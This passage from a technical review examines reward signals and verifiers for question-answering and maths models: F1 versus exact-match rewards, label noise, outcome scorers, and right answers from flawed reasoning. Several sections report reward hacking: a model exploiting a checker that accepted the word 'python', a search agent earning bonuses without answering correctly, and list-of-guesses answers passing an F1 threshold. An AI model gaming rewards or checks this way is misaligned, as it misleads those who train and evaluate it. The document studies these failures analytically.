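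A later comparison had the opposite result for plain F1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take two to four steps. They compared three rewards, using three random seeds for each: exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. After at most 180 training steps, average exact match on seven test sets was 27.1% for the exact-match reward, 30.5% for F1 and 30.7% for F1 with the minimum, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model. The exact-match reward came last at all three seeds, and none of the F1 runs stopped answering.

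The likely cause is that exact match gives a weak model too little to learn from. The training algorithm compares five attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all five score 0, the model learns nothing from them. Early in training, a little under 5% of attempts matched exactly. If attempts were independent and succeeded 5% of the time, all five would fail 0.95^5 = 77% of the time. Token F1 can still rank those failures by their overlap with the reference, so an attempt with the right surname scores above one with no overlap. Jayadas and colleagues proposed this mechanism but did not record how often all the scores in a group were identical.

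Their result also has limits. If the choice of reward made no difference, the same one of the three models would still come last at all three seeds by chance one time in nine. In a longer run at one seed, the exact-match model recovered to 31.8% and overtook one of the F1 models, so it may have learned more slowly without ending up worse. Unfinished attempts also account for much of its deficit. On multi-step questions, it failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among finished attempts that used two searches, the exact-match model was the most accurate of the three.

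The two studies do not establish that either reward is better. Partial credit helps when exact matches are rare, but it carries a risk of collapse that nobody can yet predict. Jayadas and colleagues note that neither model size nor a bonus for correct format explains when the collapse occurs. Wan and colleagues avoided the choice by replacing F1 with the cheap judge model's verdicts, and their 7-billion-parameter agent learned substantially better as a result.

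### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

A training reward can also look good while the agent gets worse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, even though its training reward was about 0.50 by then. The reward was a weighted sum of token F1 and a bonus for answers that drew on the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The agent could collect the bonus and avoid the penalties without answering correctly.

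This run therefore does not isolate the effect of F1. In a separate run with F1 as the only reward, the agent made more and more needless searches, and training collapsed within about 600 steps. Both runs come from one practitioner's experiments, and Verma warns that different evaluations of these search agents do not all agree.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the other terms by a gate that depends on F1, so that good behaviour earns little unless the answer is right. The gate is F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. It equals 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. "Smokey Robinson", with an F1 of 0.5, would still get 43% of the gate value that the correct name gets. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version for an agent trained to search less. It keeps F1 as the reward for the answer but penalises unnecessary searches only when F1 is exactly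 1.

### Why a loose label matters more under optimisation

A loose label can do only limited damage when the scorer just selects among finished chains. The scorer may learn to rank some wrong chains too highly, but the generator still produces them at the same rate. When the label is itself the reward, or when a scorer trained on it supplies the reward, training changes the generator, and any kind of wrong answer that is rewarded becomes more common.

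This need not contradict Hou's finding that a faulty checker did less harm in training than in selection. Hou's checkers made random errors that favoured no particular kind of answer, whereas an F1 threshold makes the same error every time the same word appears.

Experiments in the survey by Gupta and Joshi show how much the two kinds of error can differ in their effects. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The model learned to trigger the error, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The model did not learn to exploit a similar loophole that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward.

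An answer can pass the 0.2 threshold by listing several guesses. If the reference is one word, an answer that lists eight one-word guesses including the right one scores 2/(8 + 1) = 0.22 and counts as correct. A ninth guess would lower the score to exactly 0.2, which fails. Training a model on this label would therefore reward it for answering with a list. ModularQA is unlikely to do this, because its reading model copies one continuous phrase from the paragraph, and Khot and colleagues never trained the generator against the scorer or its labels.

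Some evidence favours a higher threshold when training a generator this way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on programming tasks that compared two faulty checkers. One mostly rejected correct programs and the other mostly accepted wrong ones, but they were equally informative in that the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs was the same. Training with the first gave a score of 16.0 and training with the second 14.6, against 20.8 with an accurate checker. The checkers' errors were random, and errors that a model can learn to trigger would widen the difference.

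## What the classifier learns from these labels

The scorer learned from much smaller pools of chains than the finished system searches. With five first sub-questions, the halving schedule gives at most 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 three-question chains per question, compared with 315 in the finished system's search. Khot and colleagues had about 14,400 training questions from DROP and 15,661 from HotpotQA, so the scorer learned from at most about 300,000 chains. Duplicates and chains that end early would lower that number.

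Khot and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, the larger of the two standard versions of RoBERTa, to predict each chain's label. They trained it for five passes over the data, using settings from early experiments without further tuning.

The generator had learned from the same training questions, so its chains in this pool may be better than those it produces for new questions. If so, the scorer's probabilities would be too high on new questions, but its ranking of the chains for any one question would not necessarily be worse.

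### What the scorer's input contains

The documentation for *ModularQA* includes one sample of the scorer's input. The sample starts with the question "How many percent of jobs were not in wholesale?" It then lists a sub-question about the percentage of jobs in wholesale, tagged for the reading model, and the answer, 12.4. The calculator step not(12.4), its result, 87.6, and an end-of-chain marker complete the sample. It contains no text from the paragraph that supplied the 12.4. One sample does not prove that the code always omits the paragraph, but the paper also describes the scorer as a model that classifies chains and mentions no other input.

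With this input, a scorer can check whether the decomposition fits the question. The word "not" means the answer requires a subtraction from 100, and the chain includes one. The scorer can also detect a reversed comparison, as in the bridge example.

The classifier cannot check whether 12.4 is in the paragraph. If the reading model had copied 21.4 from a neighbouring sentence about retail, the chain would have ended in 78.6 and looked just as good. An answer of 250% would stand out as impossible, and RoBERTa's general knowledge from pretraining might make some other figures look unlikely, but neither helps to distinguish 12.4 from 21.4.

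Khot and colleagues examined 30 questions from DROP that ModularQA failed. The decomposition caused 16 of the failures, while the reading model gave a wrong answer to a sub-question in three cases and a partial answer in one. Adding the paragraph to the scorer's input would not have fixed all the reading errors. The reading model always returns its most likely answer, so if it gets a sub-question wrong, every chain that contains that sub-question has the same mistake. The scorer could avoid the mistake only if the search had also sampled a differently worded sub-question that the reading model answered correctly.

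### The probability it estimates

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, define an outcome reward model as a classifier that approximates p(y = 1 | x), where x is the question and the chain, and y is the final-answer label. ModularQA's scorer fits this definition, and its δ is 1 minus this probability.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, leads to this probability. Take a group of training chains that the classifier cannot tell apart, and let π be the share of them with a positive label. If the classifier gives them all the score s, its average loss is

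−π log s − (1 − π) log(1 − s).

The derivative with respect to s is zero where π/s = (1 − π)/(1 − s), which means s = π. Squared error, π(1 − s)² + (1 − π)s², has its minimum at the same point. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error for their maths verifiers and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

Each chain's label is determined by whether its final answer passes the F1 test. The classifier's input leaves the label uncertain because it omits the paragraph and the reference answer. A score of 0.9 for the wholesale chain means that about nine in ten similar chains in the training pool ended in an answer that overlapped enough with the reference. The score therefore also depends on the rest of the system. A better reading model would raise the share of positive labels for the same sub-questions, and a scorer trained with the old reading model would then give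 scores that are too low.

### When label errors leave the ranking intact

The F1 labels contain errors in both directions, such as the wrong date that passes and the correct "Trojans" that fails. Suppose that these errors occur at fixed rates. A chain with a wrong final answer gets a positive label with probability a, and a chain with a correct one gets a negative label with probability b. If p is the true probability that a chain's final answer is correct, the probability of a positive label is

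(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The first term on the left covers correct chains labeled positive, and the second covers wrong chains mistakenly labeled positive. Gupta and Joshi give the same formula for the average reward in reinforcement learning with a faulty checker.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the formula becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. A chain that is correct with probability 0.1 gets a score of 0.27, one at 0.5 gets 0.55, and one at 0.9 gets 0.83. The scores are no longer calibrated, because a chain that is almost certainly wrong still gets more than 0.2. But best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, which stays the same whenever a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, every chain gets the score a, and the classifier learns nothing from the labels. If a + b is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

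Given the rates a and b, the true probability is p = (s − a)/(1 − a − b). Estimating them requires a person to check a sample of the positive and negative labels.

Fixed-rate errors do some harm even when the order stays the same. They shrink the difference between any two chains, here to 70% of its true size, so a classifier needs about twice as many examples (1/0.7²) to detect it equally reliably. ModularQA also adds its scorer's output to θ, so the size of the differences matters there as well as their order, and with these error rates λ = 10 has the effect of λ = 7.

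The invented bridge example shows how this can change which chain is chosen. Suppose the true error probability were 0.03 for the wordier of the two chains ending in "Alder" and 0.10 for the other. Lower totals are better, so the wordier chain would win with 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 against 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. After training on the noisy labels, the δ values would be 0.121 for the wordier chain and 0.17 for the other, and the wordier chain would lose by 2.01 to 1.90.

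### When label errors change the ranking

The derivation assumes that every chain has the same error rates, which is not true of labels based on F1. With a two-word reference, a prediction of up to seven words passes the 0.2 threshold if it shares one word with the reference. A wrong seven-word phrase is more likely to share a word than a wrong two-word answer, so a is higher for the longer phrase.

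The next example uses invented rates. Two chains answer the same question, and no correct answer gets a negative label (b = 0).

| Final answer | True chance of being correct | Chance that a wrong answer passes (a) | Learned score | Learned score if a were 0.2 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Seven words | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The chain with the long answer is less likely to be correct, but it gets the higher score. The scorer's input includes the final answer, so the classifier can lower its training loss by using the answer's length. Both chains have a + b far below 1, but that condition preserves the correct order only among chains that share the same rates. With the rates in the table, any seven-word answer with more than a 37% chance of being correct would outscore the two-word answer, which has a 60% chance. More training data would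 not help, because the learned scores are already the correct probabilities of a positive label.

Error rates that differ only between questions do less damage, since the scorer compares chains for the same question, but they can still weaken what it learns. If a question's options are "Alder bridge" and "Corran bridge", a is 1, because either answer earns a positive label. The classifier applies what it learns from one question to others, so many such questions would make it less sensitive to reversed comparisons elsewhere.

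Real checkers make errors that cluster in both ways. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures were correlated across eight attempts at the same problem, with a coefficient of 0.53, though the difficulty of the problems may account for part of this. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that checkers' errors are systematic and describes an easy way to look for them. The method rewrites a reference answer in a form that has the same meaning by construction, then asks the checker to compare the two, so every rejection is a mistake. Sorting these mistakes by the kind of rewriting shows how b varies with the form of the answer. The same test cannot estimate a, which matters more at a threshold as low as 0.2, because that would take pairs of answers with different meanings.

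### OpenAI's verifiers on GSM8K

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tested final-answer labels on a much larger scale by training verifiers on them. For the generator, they fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K for only two epochs, or passes over the data, because further training made its solutions too alike. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising for many more epochs, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 100 attempts peaked within the first few. They then trained the verifier for one epoch on 100 labelled solutions per problem from the generator.

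The verifier was a language model, normally a copy of the generator with a small addition that turned its output for one reserved vocabulary item into a score. While learning to score solutions, it also continued training to predict their text. Starting from the generator and continuing the text prediction both improved the results. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that both helped because a model that has learned what the generator's solutions look like can score them more accurately.

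The gain equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size comes from one comparison. A generator with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier of the same size chose one. Together they slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that gave a single answer. But they used about seven times as much computation per problem, estimated by multiplying parameters by solutions for both writing and checking.

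Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions improved accuracy further. The best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples. Voting also gives some protection against a single wrong solution with a very high score. This risk grows with the number of samples (accuracy with one chosen solution fell beyond 400 samples).

#### Scoring every token or only the end

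Cobbe and colleagues compared two ways of using the same labels. A solution-level verifier makes one prediction after reading the whole solution. A token-level verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), and each prediction is trained to match the label of the complete solution. Its score early in a solution therefore estimates how often solutions that begin this way end in the correct answer.

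The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, because the first few words of a solution barely predict the outcome. It eventually outperformed the solution-level verifier and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier already showed signs of overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution makes the model more likely to evaluate the reasoning and less likely to memorise final answers.

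Another experiment in the same paper qualifies this explanation. It used dropout, a standard method of reducing overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With 20% dropout, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level verifier did without dropout. Much of the benefit of scoring every token may therefore come from reducing overfitting, which other methods can also do.

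The token-level scores sometimes respond to a particular mistake. In one of five examples that Cobbe and colleagues picked by hand, a solution gives a total of $64 instead of adding $64, $16 and $8 to get $88. The verifier's score was already falling before the mistake, and afterwards the verifier classified the solution as incorrect. Nobody had labelled that step as wrong, but with enough solutions, a verifier can learn from final answers alone that certain kinds of step tend to precede a wrong result.

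#### Small training sets and small verifiers

Verification brought no benefit when the training set was small. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the verifier learning the answers to its training problems before it learned anything general about good reasoning. All 100 solutions to a problem share one reference answer. In a problem about dividing Beth's cookies among 16 people, the classifier can reduce its loss by memorising that the answer is 6, which doesn't help it judge solutions to other problems. Adding more problems helps prevent this much more than adding solutions to the same problem. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform fine-tuning.

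ModularQA performed better with little data. When Khot and colleagues trained it on 2,596 DROP questions, it reached an F1 of 87.0, compared with 87.8 for the full set of 14,448. They partly compensated for the smaller set by sampling more chains per question, starting from ten first sub-questions when collecting the scorer's data. Both scores are for the whole system, so the scorer's contribution is uncertain, but it probably still helped, because θ alone had reached only 80.5 with all the data. The scorer's task is also narrower, because the DROP questions that ModularQA handles fall into three types, and a classifier could learn what a good chain looks like for each from relatively few questions.

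Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They inferred that the verifier may often use fairly coarse heuristics to tell a given generator's solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly.

The size comparison alone is weak evidence for this. A large generator solves more problems at least once and produces a higher share of correct solutions, so it would raise accuracy even with a thorough verifier. A verifier much smaller than the generator still improved the results considerably, which is stronger evidence. A small model that often fails to solve a problem is unlikely to be checking every step of a larger model's solution, but it could still learn, for instance, that solutions that ignore one of the numbers in the problem tend to be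 wrong.

### Tests that change the scorer's input

Removing or altering part of a scorer's input can show which clues it uses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with several maths reward models, including a true outcome reward model with 8 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem. Xu and colleagues altered the reward model's input, had it choose a solution, and then graded the original version of that solution. The averages cover GSM8K and three harder sets of maths problems.

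| Input to the outcome reward model | Average solved, four datasets | Solved on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (a single attempt) | 24.8% | 54.0% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 74.7% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 68.6% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 32.6% | 68.8% |
| First half of the steps removed | 32.2% | 66.6% |
| Solution paired with a different question | 24.0% | 53.8% |

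Using a reward model with the full input to select solutions gained 10.4 points over a single attempt. Without the question, the gain was still 7.4 points, or 71% as large. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem.

The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. If the model ignored the question, a wrong question would do no more harm than a missing one, but it wiped out the whole gain. The model more likely compares the solution with the question whenever there is one. A wrong question makes all eight solutions look equally irrelevant, so the choice among them is close to random. When the question is missing, the model can infer much of it from the solution, because the working in a word problem usually repeats the quantities and what they refer to.

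The results for shortened solutions fit the idea of coarse heuristics better. The outcome reward model kept 75% of its gain when the second half of the steps was removed. It had evidently learned to recognise good beginnings, which make a good ending more likely. A good beginning is valid evidence for predicting the label, but a scorer that relies on it will miss some late mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used its score for the last step, which estimates the chance that the solution succeeds, much as an outcome score does. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than removing the question or swapping it for another did, especially on GSM8K. This suggests that the model compares the numbers in the solution with those in the problem. A maths scorer can do this because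 a word problem contains all the facts it needs. In ModularQA, the relevant numbers are usually in the paragraph rather than the question, and the scorer's input contains nothing to compare 12.4 with.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that two reward models of the same size can rely on different clues. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork's model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba, on altered maths solutions. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter without changing its content, changed both models' scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered Skywork's score by about 0.8 but hardly changed Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning often lowered Qwen's score by the full 1.0 but in many other cases hardly changed it,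 while Skywork's score fell less overall.

The two models' training targets may explain the difference. Skywork's model is trained to estimate the chance of success, which is almost zero for a solution to a different problem. Qwen's is trained to find the first wrong step, and every step in such a solution may be correct in itself. Tiwari and colleagues did not test this explanation by training one model on both targets. If it is right, one advantage of final-answer labels over step labels is that they penalise a chain that answers the wrong question, such as the Killgrew chain that left out Catherine.

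A verifier that is insensitive to wording may still reject an unusual method. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested general language models that were prompted to check algebra and had no training on final-answer labels. It reports that they did well on solutions in the usual form but rejected most valid solutions that took an unfamiliar route, even though a deterministic program had confirmed every step. False rejection rates were 75.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 83.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 85.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. A scorer trained on one generator's chains could have a similar weakness, since it learns which chains succeed from the kinds that the generator tends to produce.

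## Chains that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning

When chains are labeled by their final answers, a chain that reaches the right answer counts as a positive example even if its reasoning is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged this when describing their verifiers and called such solutions false positives. How much these chains mislead a scorer depends on how common they are and on whether the same flawed reasoning usually leads to right answers on other questions.

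### How a flawed chain ends in the right answer

The easiest way for a chain to reach the right answer by wrong reasoning is to guess between two options. In the invented bridge example, the chain whose only question was which bridge is longer returned "Corran". If the reading model had happened to copy "Alder" instead, the chain would have received a positive label without looking up either length.

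A chain can also reach the right answer by subtracting two irrelevant numbers. Khot and colleagues use a DROP question about how many years the services sector took to rebound. The answer is 1, because the sector shrank in 2002 and recovered in 2003. If the paragraph also mentioned an election in 1998 and a new tax in 1999, a chain that subtracted those two years would also return 1.

The method that produced training examples for ModularQA's generator could create chains that reached the right answer from irrelevant numbers. For each difference question, a program collected every pair of numbers or dates whose difference gave the answer, and wrote sub-questions for each pair. Khot and colleagues then removed chains whose wording was too different from the original question. For comparison questions, the program took numbers that appeared near the names of the two options and tried both "greater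 than" and "less than". Checking the answer could not expose an irrelevant pair, because for any two different numbers, one of the two directions gives the right option. The generator still learned to match "smaller" with "less than", probably because the two always go together when the numbers are relevant. When the numbers are irrelevant, "smaller" appears with each direction about equally often, so the errors average out.

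Errors can also cancel. ModularQA correctly answered a question about whether the Irish or the Italian group was smaller. It found 12.2% for the Irish and 6.1% for the Italians, then tested whether 12.2 is less than 6.1, which is false, so it answered Italian. Suppose the reading model had swapped the two figures and the generator had also reversed the test. The calculator would have tested whether 6.1 is greater than 12.2, which is also false, and the answer would still have been Italian. If each mistake occurs independently 10% of the time, 18% of chains contain exactly one and give the wrong answer, while 1% contain both and give the right one.

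Some HotpotQA questions can be answered from a single article. One is about the British actor, born on 10 July 1977, who starred in *12 Years a Slave*. ModularQA's first sub-question is who stars in the film, and its second is who the British actor born on that date is. The second doesn't mention the film and can be answered from an article that gives the actor's date of birth, so the final answer would have been the same if the first step had returned another member of the cast. Khot and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2019) and Trivedi and colleagues (2020) on this problem. Trivedi and colleagues call answering without combining the facts from the two articles "disconnected reasoning". Khot and colleagues suggest that such artifacts may have helped DecompRC, which has the option of answering in one step and scored 70.3 on HotpotQA against ModularQA's 61.8.

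In free-form maths solutions, the right answer sometimes appears without any support from the lines above it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls this a miracle step. In one example, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then gives the correct answer, x = 73, in the next line. The paper lists numerical coincidence as a separate cause of right answers from wrong reasoning. In one such case, a solution derives the wrong rule for winning a game, but that rule picks out as many numbers as the right one within the range the problem asks about.

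Researchers in semantic parsing met the same problem before language models wrote out their reasoning. A semantic parser translates a question into a small program and runs it on a table or database. If the training data contains only questions and answers, the parser has to search for programs that return the right answer, and some of them, known as spurious programs, do so by accident. If a football team won three matches in May and also played three home matches in April, a program that counts the April home matches would return the right answer to a question about wins in May. Khot and colleagues see a similar difficulty with yes/no sub-questions. Many irrelevant questions have the answer "yes", so getting the expected answer is little evidence that a sub-question belongs in the chain.

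### How many positive labels go to invalid chains

Suppose that 60% of the chains in a training pool are valid, and that the grader wrongly rejects 5% of these. The other 40% are invalid but end in the right answer half the time, as a guess between two options would. Out of 100 chains, 57 valid and 20 invalid ones get a positive label, so 20/77, or 26%, of the positives are invalid.

In general, if v is the share of valid chains and g is the chance that an invalid chain ends in the right answer, the invalid share of the positives is

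(1 − v)g / (0.95v + (1 − v)g).

| Valid chains (v) | Invalid chains that end in the right answer (g) | Positives that are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% (two options) | 26% |
| 60% | 25% (four options) | 15% |
| 60% | 2% (open answer) | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 16% |
| 1% | 2% | 68% |

Answers that are hard to guess keep the labels reliable only if the generator often reasons correctly, so the labels become unreliable on questions that are too hard for it. In the last row, a flawed chain reaches the right answer only one time in fifty, but valid chains are so rare that two thirds of the positives are invalid.

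### Measured frequencies

Khot and colleagues checked 40 questions by hand and found that two of ModularQA's 28 right answers came from invalid chains. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

Much larger counts exist for maths. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, asked annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to find the first wrong step, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions by open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Half of the solutions had the right final answer:

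| Source of the problems | Solutions with the right answer | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every model, as the formula predicts. Luck may not explain all of the increase, because the annotators also counted missing conditions and justifications as errors, and harder problems usually need more of both. The rates are somewhat uncertain because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed.

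*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an even more extreme result from a manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 0%. Both models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the problems were far beyond what they could reliably solve, as in the last row of the earlier table.

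#### False positives in best-of-N

Sampling more solutions does not stop models from reaching right answers by wrong reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had Llama and Qwen models write up to 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose among them. They compared the usual automatic accuracy, based on final answers, with a manual accuracy that also required sound reasoning. Both generally rose with more samples, but the gap persisted. One accepted solution assumed three values of a function without justification. Another evaluated the sum of the cube roots of 4 and 2, plus 1, as 3.318, when it is about 3.847.

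General models produced more false positives than models trained for maths. The 1.5-billion-parameter maths model had a lower false positive rate than a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that false positives inflate coverage, because a problem counts as solved even if its only right answer came from wrong reasoning. Manual checking therefore lowered coverage more than best-of-N accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. Part of the apparent gap between a scorer and an oracle comes from chains that a good scorer should not choose. The study did not include models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

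#### Newer models and different standards

How often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 55.4% of correct answers on GSM8K and 67.9% on HotpotQA, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The GSM8K figure is about 16 times the one in ProcessBench. The 2026 paper tested different models and also used a different criterion. It counts reasoning as flawed whenever the paper's own quality score is below 0.8, which covers much more than wrong steps.

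A careful count for stronger models gives a more reassuring picture. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues then sorted these errors by their role in the solution:

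- In eight solutions, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it before concluding.
- In seven, it was in a supplementary claim.
- In seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the requested answer.
- In two, the argument for the answer itself failed.

Wrong reasoning therefore led to only 1.3% of the right answers, on two questions. One asked whether the last of three listed properties of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the last property was a frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values of a certain quantity lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

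Such errors are hard to judge. Physicists agreed with a pair of debating language models 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, counting only the cases that both had examined. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds the same pattern in long reasoning traces. Two language models annotated the traces and marked 89.3% and 89.7% of the errors as unused in reaching the final answer. A scorer that rejected every trace with a wrong step would therefore reject many well-supported answers. The paper also finds that errors are more likely to be followed by a right answer on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on AIME, a maths contest with open numerical answers. On GPQA, for example, a model can write down the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option.

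### When a final-answer scorer catches the flaw

A scorer trained on final answers learns how often chains of a certain kind reach the right answer. In the example with 60% valid chains, a scorer that could distinguish valid from invalid chains would give valid ones a score of 0.95 and invalid ones 0.50. It would always rank valid chains above invalid ones without being trained on validity labels, even though 26% of its positive examples were invalid.

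The scorer marks down a flaw that usually leads to wrong answers. For example, using the circumference formula 2πr for the area of a circle gives the right number only when the radius is 2. Training problems with other radii would produce negative labels for this mistake, so the scorer could learn to give it a low score even when the radius is 2.

The scorer gives high scores to flawed reasoning that usually reaches the right answer. Suppose a sound way to answer a HotpotQA question takes two reading steps, each right 90% of the time, so the chain succeeds 81% of the time. A shortcut that reads only one article and is also right 90% of the time would score higher. More training data would only reinforce this ranking.

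Cobbe and colleagues picked five samples to illustrate their verifier. One solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the verifier gave it a low score. That score is an error when measured against the final-answer label, but Cobbe and colleagues consider it correct. The verifier also gave a low score to a fully correct solution among the five, so a single low score does not prove that it found the flaw.

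#### Outcome-trained scorers and step labels

Uesato and colleagues found stronger evidence when they compared an outcome reward model's predictions with human step labels. To their surprise, the predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train the model. This can happen because the model scores solutions without access to the reference answer. A flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer therefore gets a low score, because solutions like it usually reach wrong answers.

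The effect also appeared when they used the model to select solutions. The table shows three ways to choose among 96 solutions from a generator that had learned to imitate human solutions:

| Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

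The outcome reward model cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning by about 60%, although it was trained without labels showing which steps were wrong. The process reward model did only slightly better, by a margin well within the disagreement among raters. The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of label type, because Uesato and colleagues had few step labels and so started the process reward model from the trained outcome reward model.

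The improvement was smaller for the generator trained only on whether its final answers were right. Selection with an outcome reward model reduced its share of faulty reasoning from 19.8% to 12.4%. Such training may leave in place flaws that tend to produce right answers, which a final-answer scorer would also accept. When Uesato and colleagues instead used the outcome reward model's scores to choose the solutions the generator learned from, the share fell to 5.5%. In this experiment, training on solutions chosen by the scorer led to sounder reasoning than training on the final-answer labels the scorer had learned from.

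Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number and a wrong method seldom produces the right one by chance. On two-way comparisons or multiple-choice questions, a flawed chain reaches the right answer more often, so the scorer is less likely to give it a low score.

A scorer may also rely on features that are associated with right answers but don't guarantee valid reasoning. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) examined GSM8K solutions with at least one invalid step. Those in which every step was relevant and coherent were more than twice as likely to reach the right answer as those that fell short on these criteria. A scorer trained on final-answer labels would therefore learn to prefer relevant and coherent solutions, even among those with invalid steps.

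#### Giving the verifier the right answer

Giving a verifier the right answer does not help it much with these chains. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in the physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. The reference raised the share of wrong-answer solutions that the models flagged by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 right-answer solutions with an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, though the uncertainty interval includes zero. A simple rule that flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference would have missed all 24. It would still have scored 0.888 on balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for flawed and flawless solutions, while the models averaged 0.796 with the reference.

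*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar result for four smaller models that checked solutions step by step. Giving them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the effect in the twelfth was negligible.

### Labelling the validity of the chain

People can instead judge whether a chain supports its answer. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) collected such judgments for QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each question and its correct answer, a search engine used shared words to assemble up to ten two-fact chains from a large collection of sentences. One chain explains that rivers flowing over rocks form soil because rivers erode the rocks they flow over and soil forms when rocks erode. Three crowd workers judged whether each chain was a reasonable argument for the answer.

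The resulting dataset, eQASC, contains 98,780 chains, and the workers judged only 26% of them valid. Every chain accompanies a correct answer, so labelling chains by their final answer would have marked them all as positive and been wrong about 74% of them. The 74% figure is a poor estimate of how often a generator reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because the search engine started from the correct answer and retrieved facts to go with it. The dataset is more useful for testing whether a model can recognise valid chains when all the answers are correct.

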